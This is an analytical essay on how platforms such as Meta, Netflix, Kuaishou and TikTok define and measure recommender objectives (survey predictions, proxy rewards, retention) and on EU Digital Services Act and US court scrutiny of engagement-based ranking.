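Meta reports that every use of UTIS it has described improved a "tier 0 user retention metric", and it presents better recommendations as a way to encourage people to return more often. In their RecSys abstract, its engineers say they want users to feel "this app knows me!" and expect this to lead to long-term retention. The model is trained on interest, but Meta also treats interest as a means to retention. Meta doesn't say what it would have done if ratings had improved and retention had fallen.

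Bakhshi and colleagues judged survey questions by this standard too. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they asked users in 18 countries one of three questions about a video: whether it matched their interests (58,872 answers), whether it was worth their time (76,263), or how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like it (63,708). They then tested whether each answer helped predict if the user would come back and watch videos the next day, using a model that already included the user's activity over the previous 28 days.

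| Information used | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With interest match | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| With intent to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. This doesn't contradict Meta's claim that UTIS improved retention. A person's opinion of one video may do little to predict whether they return the next day, but a ranking that favours videos that match people's interests changes everything they see. A test on 10 million users can also detect very small effects.

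When retention is the standard for choosing a question, "Was this video worth your time?" comes last of the three, although it is arguably the closest to asking about value. The top-ranked question asks users to predict the outcome the company wants. Someone who wishes they could stop watching a certain kind of video, but can't, should truthfully answer "very likely".

Ranking by predicted intent to return raised sessions per user by 0.03% in a 14-day test (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%). The paper acknowledges that a next-day model and a two-week test don't establish any longer-run effect on users, although its subtitle refers to "Long-Term User Value".

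### What an answer measures

A video can match someone's interests without doing them any good. Betting tips match the interests of a person who is trying to give up gambling. A clip on recognising the signs of a stroke may match nobody's interests, but a viewer who gave it one out of five might be very glad a year later to have seen it. Both companies survey viewers during or just after the video, and neither asks again a year later. Viewers can therefore report their reaction to the video, but not whether they will still be glad they watched it.

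Kuaishou's engineers make a similar distinction. They say that interest questionnaires capture fairly long-term tastes, and that questionnaires about values capture underlying attitudes. They chose to capture "immediate experience quality" with their own questionnaire because that was what they wanted to predict.

The choice of survey question also affects which videos benefit. Bakhshi and colleagues found that for videos about learning, motivation and DIY, intent to return correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interest match (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interest match (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). A feed trained on the interest question may therefore undervalue useful videos on subjects that people don't think of as their interests.

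Meta's *Friend bubbles enhancing social discovery on Facebook Reels* (2026) describes a model for another Reels feature, trained on random users' answers to whether they feel close to a particular friend in real life. This question is less vague than whether a video matched one's interests, and easier to answer well. People know who their close friends are, and the answer won't usually change within a day.

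Even so, there is good evidence that survey answers contain information that actions lack. Bakhshi and colleagues found little statistical overlap between intent to return and any engagement signal. That alone isn't conclusive, because random answers would overlap even less, but the answers also improved predictions of who came back, which random answers wouldn't have done. In their live test, people also reported 1.36% less content and pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often. After TikTok launched its survey model, Yu and colleagues saw reports fall by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These reductions are harder to dismiss than better survey scores, because they reflect what people did without being asked a question.

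*CLEAR* (2026) shows more directly how behaviour can be a misleading guide to users' interests. It describes a recommendation system that infers users' interests, lists them in plain language and lets users correct the list. Of the interests users rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without personal interest, and another 29% were interests they no longer had. A system with only the viewing records would have kept recommending videos on all these interests.

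## Netflix and Kuaishou: a value score used as the training reward

Meta's survey model predicts what users would say about a video, and a formula then sets how much that prediction counts in the ranking. Netflix and Kuaishou instead apply their definition of value during training. Their engineers score recommendations by how valuable they were, and train the recommender to favour those with a high score, or reward. X can change its weights without retraining, but a company that trains on a reward has to retrain the recommender whenever it changes its definition of value.

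*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes an intermediate approach, which keeps the usual weighted average but uses a learning system to choose the weights that maximise an overall goal such as long-term retention.

### Why retention makes a poor training signal

Netflix says its recommender should maximise members' long-term satisfaction. It can't observe satisfaction, so it has long looked at whether members keep paying. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) described A/B tests that aimed to improve retention and medium-term engagement.

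Retention is harder to train on. In *GenRec*, a paper about a new Netflix recommender, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) call true long-term metrics "noisy and delayed". A member on a monthly plan renews only once a month, and a renewal is at least as hard to trace to particular recommendations as a return visit. Some members cancel because they are short of money or have finished the one show they joined for. Most members would have stayed whatever Netflix recommended, so their renewals provide very little evidence about the quality of the recommendations.

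Even a simple test needs a lot of people. Suppose 97% of members renew in a given month and a better ranking would raise that to 97.05%. By a standard rule of thumb, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement needs about

16 × 0.97 × 0.03 / 0.0005² ≈ 1.9 million members

in each group. Netflix can afford some tests of that size, but not one for every small adjustment to a model with billions of parameters.

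Short-video apps can measure retention sooner because people can return several times a day. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) makes retention itself the target of reinforcement learning.

### Building a proxy reward

Netflix instead trains on a proxy reward, a score it calculates from earlier signals. Members' behaviour after a click is more informative than the click itself. For example, someone who finishes a series in a week and gives it a thumbs-up probably enjoyed it, while someone who finishes it and gives it a thumbs-down probably didn't, even though both watched for the same number of hours.

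The reward can use information that the recommender doesn't have when it makes a recommendation. By the time engineers train the next model, for example, the logs may show whether a member finished a recommended series. The newest records are always incomplete, though. If engineers wait for the missing outcomes, the model falls behind on new releases, so they may have to predict those outcomes instead.

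Netflix engineers call the repeated improvement of this score "reward engineering". One round might go like this:

1. Engineers notice that members who try an unfamiliar genre and finish a series in it tend to stay longer. They propose a bonus for such plays.
2. They recalculate the reward for past plays and train a new recommender on it.
3. They run an A/B test of the new recommender against the current one.
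4. They check whether retention improved along with the proxy. If the proxy rose and retention didn't, they revise the reward and start again.

Retention therefore remains the standard, although the recommender never trains on it directly. The fourth step is the slowest and least certain, for the same reasons that retention is unsuitable for training. Netflix also researches proxy metrics for judging experiments when the primary objectives are "insensitive or delayed".

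### How the reward changes what the model learns

GenRec is built on a language model. It takes a member's viewing history as text input and scores every title in the catalogue. The training examples are mostly long plays or plays that received strong explicit feedback. Separate reward models give each example a weight, which multiplies its loss during training.

Suppose the log contains many examples that look identical to the model. Let nᵢ be the number in which the member chose title i, wᵢ their average weight, and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to title i. The total loss is

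loss = −(n₁ · w₁ · log(p₁) + n₂ · w₂ · log(p₂) + …)

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the loss is smallest when each pᵢ is title i's share of the total n · w. Here is the result for three titles with invented numbers.

| | Plays | Average weight | Plays × weight | Prediction without weights | Prediction with weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality show | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
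| Drama series | 30 | 1.5 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mobile game | 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Without weights, the model would put the reality show first because members play it most, but the weights put the drama first because it accounts for the largest share of the reward. YouTube similarly weights clicks by seconds watched, but Netflix's weights can reflect anything its reward models estimate.

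Li and colleagues describe two kinds of reward. One estimates how strongly a play is associated with good long-term outcomes, such as members returning or exploring more of the catalogue. The other rebalances viewing between films, games, live events and podcasts, and between new and old titles, to meet business objectives. Training combines the two into a single weight. The game's weight of 2.5 could come from players staying with Netflix for years or from Netflix wanting more people to notice its games, and the recommender would be trained the same way in either case.

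In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix traffic, GenRec raised the company's core online metric, which the paper doesn't name, by a statistically significant 0.006%. The test compared a new type of model with the old one, so it didn't isolate the effect of the rewards. Full reinforcement learning brought further offline gains in early experiments, but Netflix set the approach aside because of the training cost.

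### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

Medical statisticians call an early measurement that replaces a later outcome a surrogate. A doctor might use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, for example. For finishing a series to be a good surrogate for retention when Netflix changes its ranking, three things should be true:

- Members who finish series are more likely to stay.
- Getting more members to finish a series causes more of them to stay.
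- The ranking change affects retention only by changing how many members finish.

Members who finish a series can be more likely to renew even if finishing it doesn't cause them to. Suppose Netflix has 500 keen members, of whom 98% renew, and 500 lukewarm ones, of whom 90% renew. Keen members finish more series, but finishing one has no effect on anyone's decision to renew.

| | Keen members who finish | Lukewarm members who finish | Renewals among all 1,000 |
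| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 300 | 100 | 940 |
| After Netflix promotes shorter series | 400 | 250 | 940 |

Before the change, 96% of finishers renew, compared with 92.7% of everyone else. This gap exists only because people who were already more likely to renew were also more likely to finish. The 250 extra finishers therefore add no renewals, although an analyst who took the gap as the effect of finishing would expect about eight more.

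The third condition can also fail. If Netflix got people to finish series by starting each new episode automatically, some might cancel because they resented losing their evenings. More people would then finish series while retention fell, even if finishing a series was good for retention in itself.

A 2022 Google study, *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, searched the logs of a platform with billions of users for behaviour that could stand in for long-term user experience. Among people who had started out visiting equally often, those who watched or read a wider variety of content were more likely to be visiting more often five months later. The researchers then used this and other predictive behaviours as rewards in a recommender trained by reinforcement learning.

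Matching people on their initial visits removes one source of error, since frequent visitors have more chances to try different things. But someone whose interest in the platform is already growing may both explore more and visit more, and we can't rule that out from logs. A stronger check is to see whether, across many past A/B tests, the changes that raised variety also raised visits.

### What Netflix's studies mean by value

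Two recent studies by Netflix researchers estimate what recommendations are worth. One, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), models the choices of two million American members. In the model, a member chooses one title or nothing each day, and a recommendation adds to a title's appeal. The paper then estimates how much less people would watch with worse recommendations.

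| Replacement for Netflix's current recommender | Change in engagement |
| --- | --- |
| The method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between categories had a correlation of 0.86 with the switching measured in a randomised experiment that changed how prominently Netflix displayed different categories.

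In this study, "value" means value to the firm. Zielnicki and colleagues use engagement and variety as stand-ins for it because both correlate strongly with satisfaction and retention. They decline to make precise claims about the benefit to viewers, since retention could rise in different ways, with different effects on welfare. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, Guy Aridor, one of the researchers, cites evidence from other streaming platforms that varied viewing correlates with long-run satisfaction. Because that evidence is also a correlation, it meets only the first condition for a surrogate.

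The second study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), analysed an experiment on 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements increased viewing and moved it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

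Aridor and colleagues argue that people watch a newly recommended title only if they prefer it to watching nothing, but in their model that preference includes the recommendation bonus. Suppose a film has a true value of −0.2 to a member, where 0 is the value of doing something else, and a place on the homepage adds a bonus of 0.5. The total is 0.3, so the member watches it, and the number of plays is the same whatever the bonus represents. The member may well be better off if the bonus represents time saved searching, but has lost 0.2 if it only represents how hard the film was to overlook.

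Nearly all the researchers on the two studies worked for Netflix at the time, which is another reason to read "value" as the company's measure. Their affiliation doesn't make the estimates wrong, and few outsiders could have run the experiments.

### OneRec: generating a feed and scoring it

At Kuaishou, a single model both finds videos and ranks them. Deng, Wang and colleagues introduced the first version in *OneRec* (2025) and reported a 1.6% rise in watch time. In June 2025, Kuaishou's engineers described a larger system in *OneRec Technical Report*.

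OneRec represents each video by three codes, which run from a broad category to fine detail. The model reads the user's history and generates three codes one at a time, as a chatbot generates words, and the system looks up the matching video. The model first learns to generate the codes of videos that the old recommender displayed, which limits how far it can improve on that recommender. Reinforcement learning is meant to remove that limit.

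The main reward is the P-Score, or preference score. A neural network learns it from records of what users did with each video, such as clicking, watching for a long time or liking. The engineers say that adding up predictions with hand-set weights is inaccurate and not personal enough, and they present the P-Score as a learned replacement. But the loss they print for it is a weighted sum, with one term for each action:

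loss = Σ wₐ · [−yₐ · log(p) − (1 − yₐ) · log(1 − p)]

Here yₐ is 1 if the user took action a, wₐ is a weight that the engineers adjust, and p is the P-Score. The same p has to serve for every action. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

p = Σ wₐ · P(action a) / Σ wₐ

The best possible P-Score is therefore the weighted average of the action probabilities. Suppose the weights are 1 for a long view, 2 for a like and 2 for a comment, and a user has a 50% chance of a long view, a 4% chance of liking and a 2% chance of commenting. The P-Score should be (0.50 + 0.08 + 0.04)/5, or 0.124. It varies between users because the probabilities do, as in X's formula. A network trained to predict this average directly may be more accurate than one that predicts each action separately, but people still choose the weights.

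During training, OneRec generates 512 videos for each of a sample of users. The reward model scores them, and each video's advantage is

advantage = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If four videos scored 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20, their advantages would be about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the fourth video more likely and the first two less likely. The advantage compares videos only within a group, so the model learns to favour the highest-scoring of 512 videos even if the user would have been better off closing the app.

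### Safeguards against exploiting the reward

A system that maximises a reward may score highly in ways its designers didn't intend, which engineers call reward hacking. OneRec's engineers saw a mild case in an experiment that used predicted viewing as the only reward. Letting the model learn from its own latest outputs raised predicted viewing by 5.6% compared with learning from an earlier model's outputs. But time in the app barely changed. It was 1.56% higher than with the old recommender when the model learned from its own latest outputs, and 1.51% higher when it learned from the earlier model's. The engineers blamed a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking".

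Another problem was that, after reinforcement learning, more than half of the three-code combinations OneRec generated matched no video. This was possible because there are far more combinations than videos. The engineers added a second reward for valid combinations. When they gave it only to the model's five most likely outputs, the model learned to make those five valid, but the share of valid combinations among the rest rose and then fell. When they instead picked five of the 128 outputs at random, any output could be picked, and the share of valid combinations rose to 95%.

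A third reward limits how often OneRec shows clipped and reused videos from accounts that mass-produce them. Without filters, OneRec showed considerably more of these videos than the old system did, and the learned P-Score rated them as videos users preferred. Kuaishou now uses a hand-written rule that multiplies their P-Scores by a number below 1 whenever they exceed a set share of recommendations. This cut their exposure by 9.59% and kept watch time stable.

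### Where the live gains came from

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic in its main app and in Kuaishou Lite. In one version, OneRec generated the recommendations on its own. In the other, the reward model also selected the best of OneRec's suggestions before users saw them. The figures compare both versions with the old recommender.

| | Generated only | Also selected by the reward model |
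| --- | --- | --- |
| Time in app, Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Time in app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | −1.56% | +5.27% |

Training on the reward made the generator perform as well as a recommender that Kuaishou had refined for years, and the generator cost about a tenth as much to run. Almost all the improvement beyond that came from using the score again after training to select from the generator's output, as a value formula does. The version with selection also raised LT7, Kuaishou's measure of seven-day retention, by 0.05% in the main app and 0.08% in Kuaishou Lite.

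### From a reward model to watch time

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (August 2025) describes a version that learns from what real users did with the videos they saw. The engineers say they made the change because generating and scoring extra videos took so much computation that they could do it for only 1% of users, and because the recommender could exploit mistakes in the reward model.

The new reward compares how long someone watched a video with how long the same person watched other videos of similar length, which reduces duration bias. Videos in the top quarter of each training batch get +1, videos the user marked "dislike" get −1, and the rest are not used in training.

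The engineers say that rewards based on user feedback avoid reward hacking. Such rewards do prevent one kind, since the model can't earn a reward for a video that nobody watched. But the feedback is mostly viewing time, so a video that people watch for a long time and later regret watching still earns +1. The live comparison below shows how much the choice of reward mattered. All three versions had a new network design, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the gains themselves.

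| Change from the first OneRec, Kuaishou app | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time in app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Videos forwarded | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

A reward based on viewing time led to slightly more time in the app than one that also counted likes and comments, but the second reward led to many more likes and comments. Kuaishou's most important metric is time in the app. The version it tested for wider use relied on user feedback alone. In a week-long test, that version increased time in the app by 0.47% and LT7 by 0.07% in Kuaishou. In Kuaishou Lite, the increases were 0.74% and 0.03%.

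In a separate group, OneRec-V2 handled every request. Time in the app rose again, but views of "cold-start" videos, new ones with little data behind them, fell by 44.7% in Kuaishou and 36.7% in Kuaishou Lite. Such a loss could discourage new creators, and a week of viewer retention figures wouldn't show that effect. The engineers call the drop a critical challenge. They also acknowledge that their reward uses fixed rules to link short-term behaviour to long-term value, and that the model doesn't optimise long-term value directly.

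Kuaishou has since built related systems for live streams (OneLive) and shopping (OneMall), both cited in *OneReason Technical Report* (2026). *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) starts from OneLive and uses predicted clicks, long views and other actions to steer the model while it generates recommendations. Like the selection step in the first OneRec, this applies a judgement of value after training. The paper reports more predicted clicks as one of the benefits, which is to be expected because the system can use predicted clicks to guide its recommendations.

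### Satisfaction, habit or nothing better to watch

Netflix and Kuaishou both treat retention as evidence that people are satisfied. It is better evidence at Netflix, because members pay to stay. Kuaishou is free, so a return visit shows only that someone chose to spend a little time there. But Netflix subscriptions renew automatically, so a member who has forgotten about theirs still counts as retained.

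Much of Netflix's retention probably has little to do with its recommender. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that members would still watch 84% as much if Netflix recommended titles at random. People also stay for particular shows, including ones that no other service carries. Neither Netflix study varied what competitors offered, so they can't show how many members stay for lack of an alternative.

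An A/B test avoids part of this problem. Both groups have the same catalogue, prices and competitors, so if more members of one group stay subscribed, the ranking is the likely cause. The test still can't show whether the new ranking kept them by recommending things they were glad to have watched or by making the service harder to stop using.

Some recommendation systems are designed to build habits. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify system that combines a model of whether someone will briefly try a podcast or playlist with a "stickiness" model, which forecasts how strong a listening habit they will form. The system is based on the hypothesis that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by creating habits. That is plausible for someone who finds a podcast they look forward to every week, but a forecast of repeated listening would be the same for a podcast they play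 only because it comes on automatically.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute defines long-term user value by people's deliberative, forward-looking preferences. It suggests asking people about these preferences directly or relying on signals that take some effort to give. By that definition, a platform would need to ask some of the people who stayed whether they were glad they did. It could then compare their answers across the two groups of an A/B test, as it does with retention.

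## What platforms must disclose about their ranking aims

Outsiders have learned about ranking aims mostly from leaked documents, engineers' papers and X's voluntary release of its code. The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires platforms to describe what their ranking systems take into account. It is much less clear that platforms must reveal how they decide whether a ranking change is a success.

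### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 covers online platforms in general, not just the largest. A platform must set out the "main parameters" of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change them. It must at least state the most significant criteria for what the system suggests and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The purpose, according to the law's preamble, is for users to understand how platforms prioritise information for them (Prighter's *Recital 70*).

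The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters, and notes that platforms don't have to describe every one. The article doesn't mention weights, so a rough order of importance with reasons may be enough to comply.

Disclosing only the rough order of the signals can leave out what matters most, which is how much more one counts than another. Suppose a platform discloses that replies count more than likes because they show stronger interest. That is true whether a reply is worth ten likes or two, but the two weights can produce different rankings. In this reference's first example, which compared a pleasant post with one that starts arguments, the post that starts arguments came first when a reply was worth ten likes. If a reply is worth two, the pleasant post comes first, with 0.12 points against 0.10.

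Article 27 doesn't mention training objectives or launch metrics either. A regulator could argue that a launch metric is sometimes one of the "reasons" a platform has to give. If a company raised the weight on comments because tests showed that this brought people back, a full explanation would mention return visits. But the company could also say that comments show interest, and the wording doesn't plainly rule that answer out. A 2023 analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog warned that the article's value would depend on how it was interpreted.

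Article 38 applies only to "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological list is the simplest way to comply. Because the article restricts only profiling, a platform could apparently also comply by showing everyone the videos with the most total watch time. Offering an alternative doesn't reveal the aim of the default feed, which most people use.

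Very large platforms must also assess the systemic risks that their services create, including through the design of their recommenders (Article 34), and take effective measures against those risks (Article 35). They must pay for an independent audit every year and give regulators and approved researchers access to data. Regulators can therefore find out much more than users can, and *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the law's effect depends on what these oversight bodies do. The public versions of the risk reports are less useful. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them legalistic and hard to understand, and point out that they don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

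### One of Meta's system cards

Meta publishes "system cards" that describe the AI systems behind its products. Meta said in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that it was releasing categories covering the "vast majority" of the signals it used to rank Feed posts from people's own connections. The current card for those posts, *Facebook Feed AI system*, dates from June 2026.

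Meta describes the aim of its ranking in several ways on this one page. The system predicts what users will find "most valuable and relevant". Meta wants them to see content they "enjoy and find interesting". The models help to select posts users are "most likely to engage with", and a "relevance score" decides the order. These are different aims, though Meta treats them as interchangeable. For example, someone may value a friend's post about a death in the family without enjoying it.

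Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes the order of videos in the video tab more bluntly, as a prediction of which ones a user is most likely to engage with. Readers can't tell from the cards whether the two products have different aims or are just described differently.

The Feed card is more specific about predictions, and lists signals that influence each one. Here are some of them.

| What Meta predicts | One of the signals it lists |
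| --- | --- |
| Scrolling past a post instead of engaging with it | Average time spent on each post |
| Skipping a video channel | Engagement with sports content in the past 30 days |
| Opening a link to another website, and how long the user will stay there | Share of such links the user clicked in the past 14 days |
| Opening the list of people who reacted to a post | Average length of the comments |
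| Clicking "Show more" if the option appears | An embedding that represents the viewer |

These are all predictions of behaviour. The "Show more" prediction comes closest to a stated preference, since people press that button to ask for similar posts, but pressing it raises those posts' ranking scores only temporarily. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model has learned, and no user could work out from that entry what Facebook has inferred about them.

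Compared with the four places where an aim can sit, the card covers one well and another in part.

| Where the aim sits | What the Feed card discloses |
| --- | --- |
| Stated purpose | Value, relevance, enjoyment and interest |
| Training objective | Many of the predicted actions, but not how Meta measures the models' errors |
| Value formula | That a score exists, but not its formula or weights |
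| Launch metric | Nothing |

Meta separately indicates how often it uses its main predictions. This frequency does not show how much weight each prediction has, because one that Meta uses for every post could still have very little influence on each post's ranking.

Spammers could exploit published weights, and Meta notes that its models and signals change frequently, so a published list would soon be out of date. These reasons for secrecy are weaker for launch metrics, because team goals typically last for months and a spammer learns little from knowing that Meta tests changes for their effect on daily visits.

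### The cases against TikTok, Meta and X

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large platforms, has started to examine the ranking itself. After opening formal proceedings, it may publish preliminary findings, which are closer to charges than to a verdict. The company can then inspect the evidence and reply. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) explains that only a later non-compliance decision can lead to a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also close a case by accepting binding commitments.

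In early December 2026, the cases on recommender design stood as follows.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Final decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | February 2024 | February 2026 (addictive design) and November 2026 (the For You feed) | None |
| Meta | May 2024 | July 2026 (addictive design) | None |
| X | December 2023, widened in January 2026 | Still under investigation | None |

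The February findings on TikTok covered infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications as well as the recommender. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Platforms usually count frequent visits as a success, so a ranking change that made people open TikTok more often could pass the company's launch test and worry the regulator for the same reason. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*.

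The November findings address ranking more directly. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects to "rabbit holes", in which a user who interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials told reporters this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials had deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition.

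According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and suggests disabling viewing time as a signal.

Ending TikTok's use of viewing time could mean at least three things. TikTok could set the weight on predicted playtime to zero, stop predicting playtime altogether, or stop using people's viewing history as an input to any prediction. If it only changed the weight, the model could still use someone's history of watching sad videos to predict that they are likely to "like" another one, and rank that video highly. Removing viewing time everywhere would be a much bigger change, because TikTok would lose its most plentiful signal.

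Outsiders can't yet check the Commission's claim because investigators are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos, and one official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. That is reasonable for judging what the feed does to users, but tests of the feed's output can't show what TikTok's engineers were trying to achieve. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate".

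*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok's risk report for 2025 deals with what the company calls "Concentrated Content". TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing runs of similar videos on sensitive themes, but doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates. It rates the remaining risk as medium, citing among its evidence how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok *doesn't* remove, so removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by whether those people's feeds change.

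The Commission's July findings on Meta are similar to its February findings on TikTok. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* lists the changes the Commission suggested, including turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making recommendations "less focused on engagement". Meta disputes the allegations. On November 30 the Commission made separate commitments by Meta binding, but these cover reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation, not ranking, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

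X is the only one of the three that the Commission has fined under the DSA. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the €120 million fine of December 2025 was for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers. In January 2026 the Commission widened its older investigation to cover X's move to a Grok-based recommender, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. On the same day it opened a new case about sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot. On December 3, Vergnolle's (2026) *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* still treated the chatbot case as a test of whether the Commission would enforce the law.

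inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings under the DSA so far, but fines only for X and the online retailers Temu and AliExpress. The Commission tells critics of its pace that its decisions have to survive in court.

In September 2026 it also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Under that wording, Meta could argue that it already complies because its Reels ranking uses predicted survey answers, even if those answers have only a small effect on the feed.

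### Time spent in the American trials

Courts can also make companies explain their goals, because lawyers can question executives under oath. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a woman, now 20, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury found that both companies had designed their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports damages of $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%.

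Mark Zuckerberg testified that Meta did not try to increase users' screen time. According to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Meta, YouTube responsible for California teen’s addiction to social media*, he described higher use as a measure of success and said, "If you make your product better, then people will use it more."

Even if people use a product more when they value it more, an increase in use doesn't show that they value it more, because the product may have become harder to put down. The distinction between a goal and a measure of success also matters less than it sounds, because if a company keeps the changes that raise use and drops the ones that lower it, use will tend to rise whether or not anyone was told to increase it. Facebook's internal documents from 2021 described decisions of this kind, and TikTok's leaked document named time spent as a route to its main goal.

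In other testimony, reported in The News' *‘Addictive by design’*, experts and executives suggested that Meta prioritised young people because they were more likely to stay for years. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, denied that extreme use was evidence of addiction and called it "problematic" instead.

The defendants mostly disputed what had caused the harm. Meta pointed to the woman's difficult home life and said none of her therapists had blamed social media. YouTube said it was closer to television than to social media, and that she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for an average of one minute a day. But her lawyers only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, as Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains.

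The verdict provides little information about ranking aims. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the judge told jurors to ignore the content the woman had seen, and her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Jurors could find those features negligent without deciding what the recommender was trained to predict.

The Los Angeles verdict is not final. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) report that Meta and YouTube appealed in July. The case was a test for more than 1,600 similar ones. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state laws on child exploitation. In August, Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle claims by a majority of US states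 that it had deliberately designed addictive features, according to a news agency report in TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

### Judging a feed by long-term user value

The European and American cases mostly concern whether a design does harm. In March 2025, the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed judging ranking by long-term user value instead, meaning how well it serves the preferences people have when they think ahead. To justify a recommendation under this test, a company needs evidence of wishes that users, or a representative sample of them, have expressed, not just evidence that people engaged with it.

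The institute considers people's own controls and settings the most robust evidence, where the platform has them. But only a fraction of users change their settings, so platforms may also look at which accounts people follow, survey a sample of users, or predict how everyone else would answer. They could also bring together small groups to discuss at length what the recommender should do, and apply the conclusions to all users.

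As a check, the institute suggests that outsiders survey people on whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control over it. These surveys could detect regret about a whole evening, which surveys about single videos, such as YouTube's and Meta's, can miss.

A company could combine such a survey with a holdout test, in which it keeps a random group of users on an older ranking for a year or more while everyone else gets each new change. Comparing the groups shows the combined effect of many changes too small or too slow to show up in two-week tests. Facebook ran a similar comparison for two years when it tested removing its quality terms.

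The main practical objection is cost. Suppose 30% of users regret their time on an app, and a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 29%. By the same rule of thumb as in the Netflix example, it needs about

16 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.01² = 33,600 answers

from each group. If 2% of people respond, it has to survey about 1.7 million people in each. The largest platforms could do this once or twice a year. A smaller one might not have enough users, and no company could do it for every change.

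Holdout tests can also harm the people in them. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, about a control group of roughly 10% of users who didn't receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after the app showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A company can reduce this danger by giving safety features to everyone and withholding only changes meant to increase use, though it can't always tell in advance which changes will protect people.

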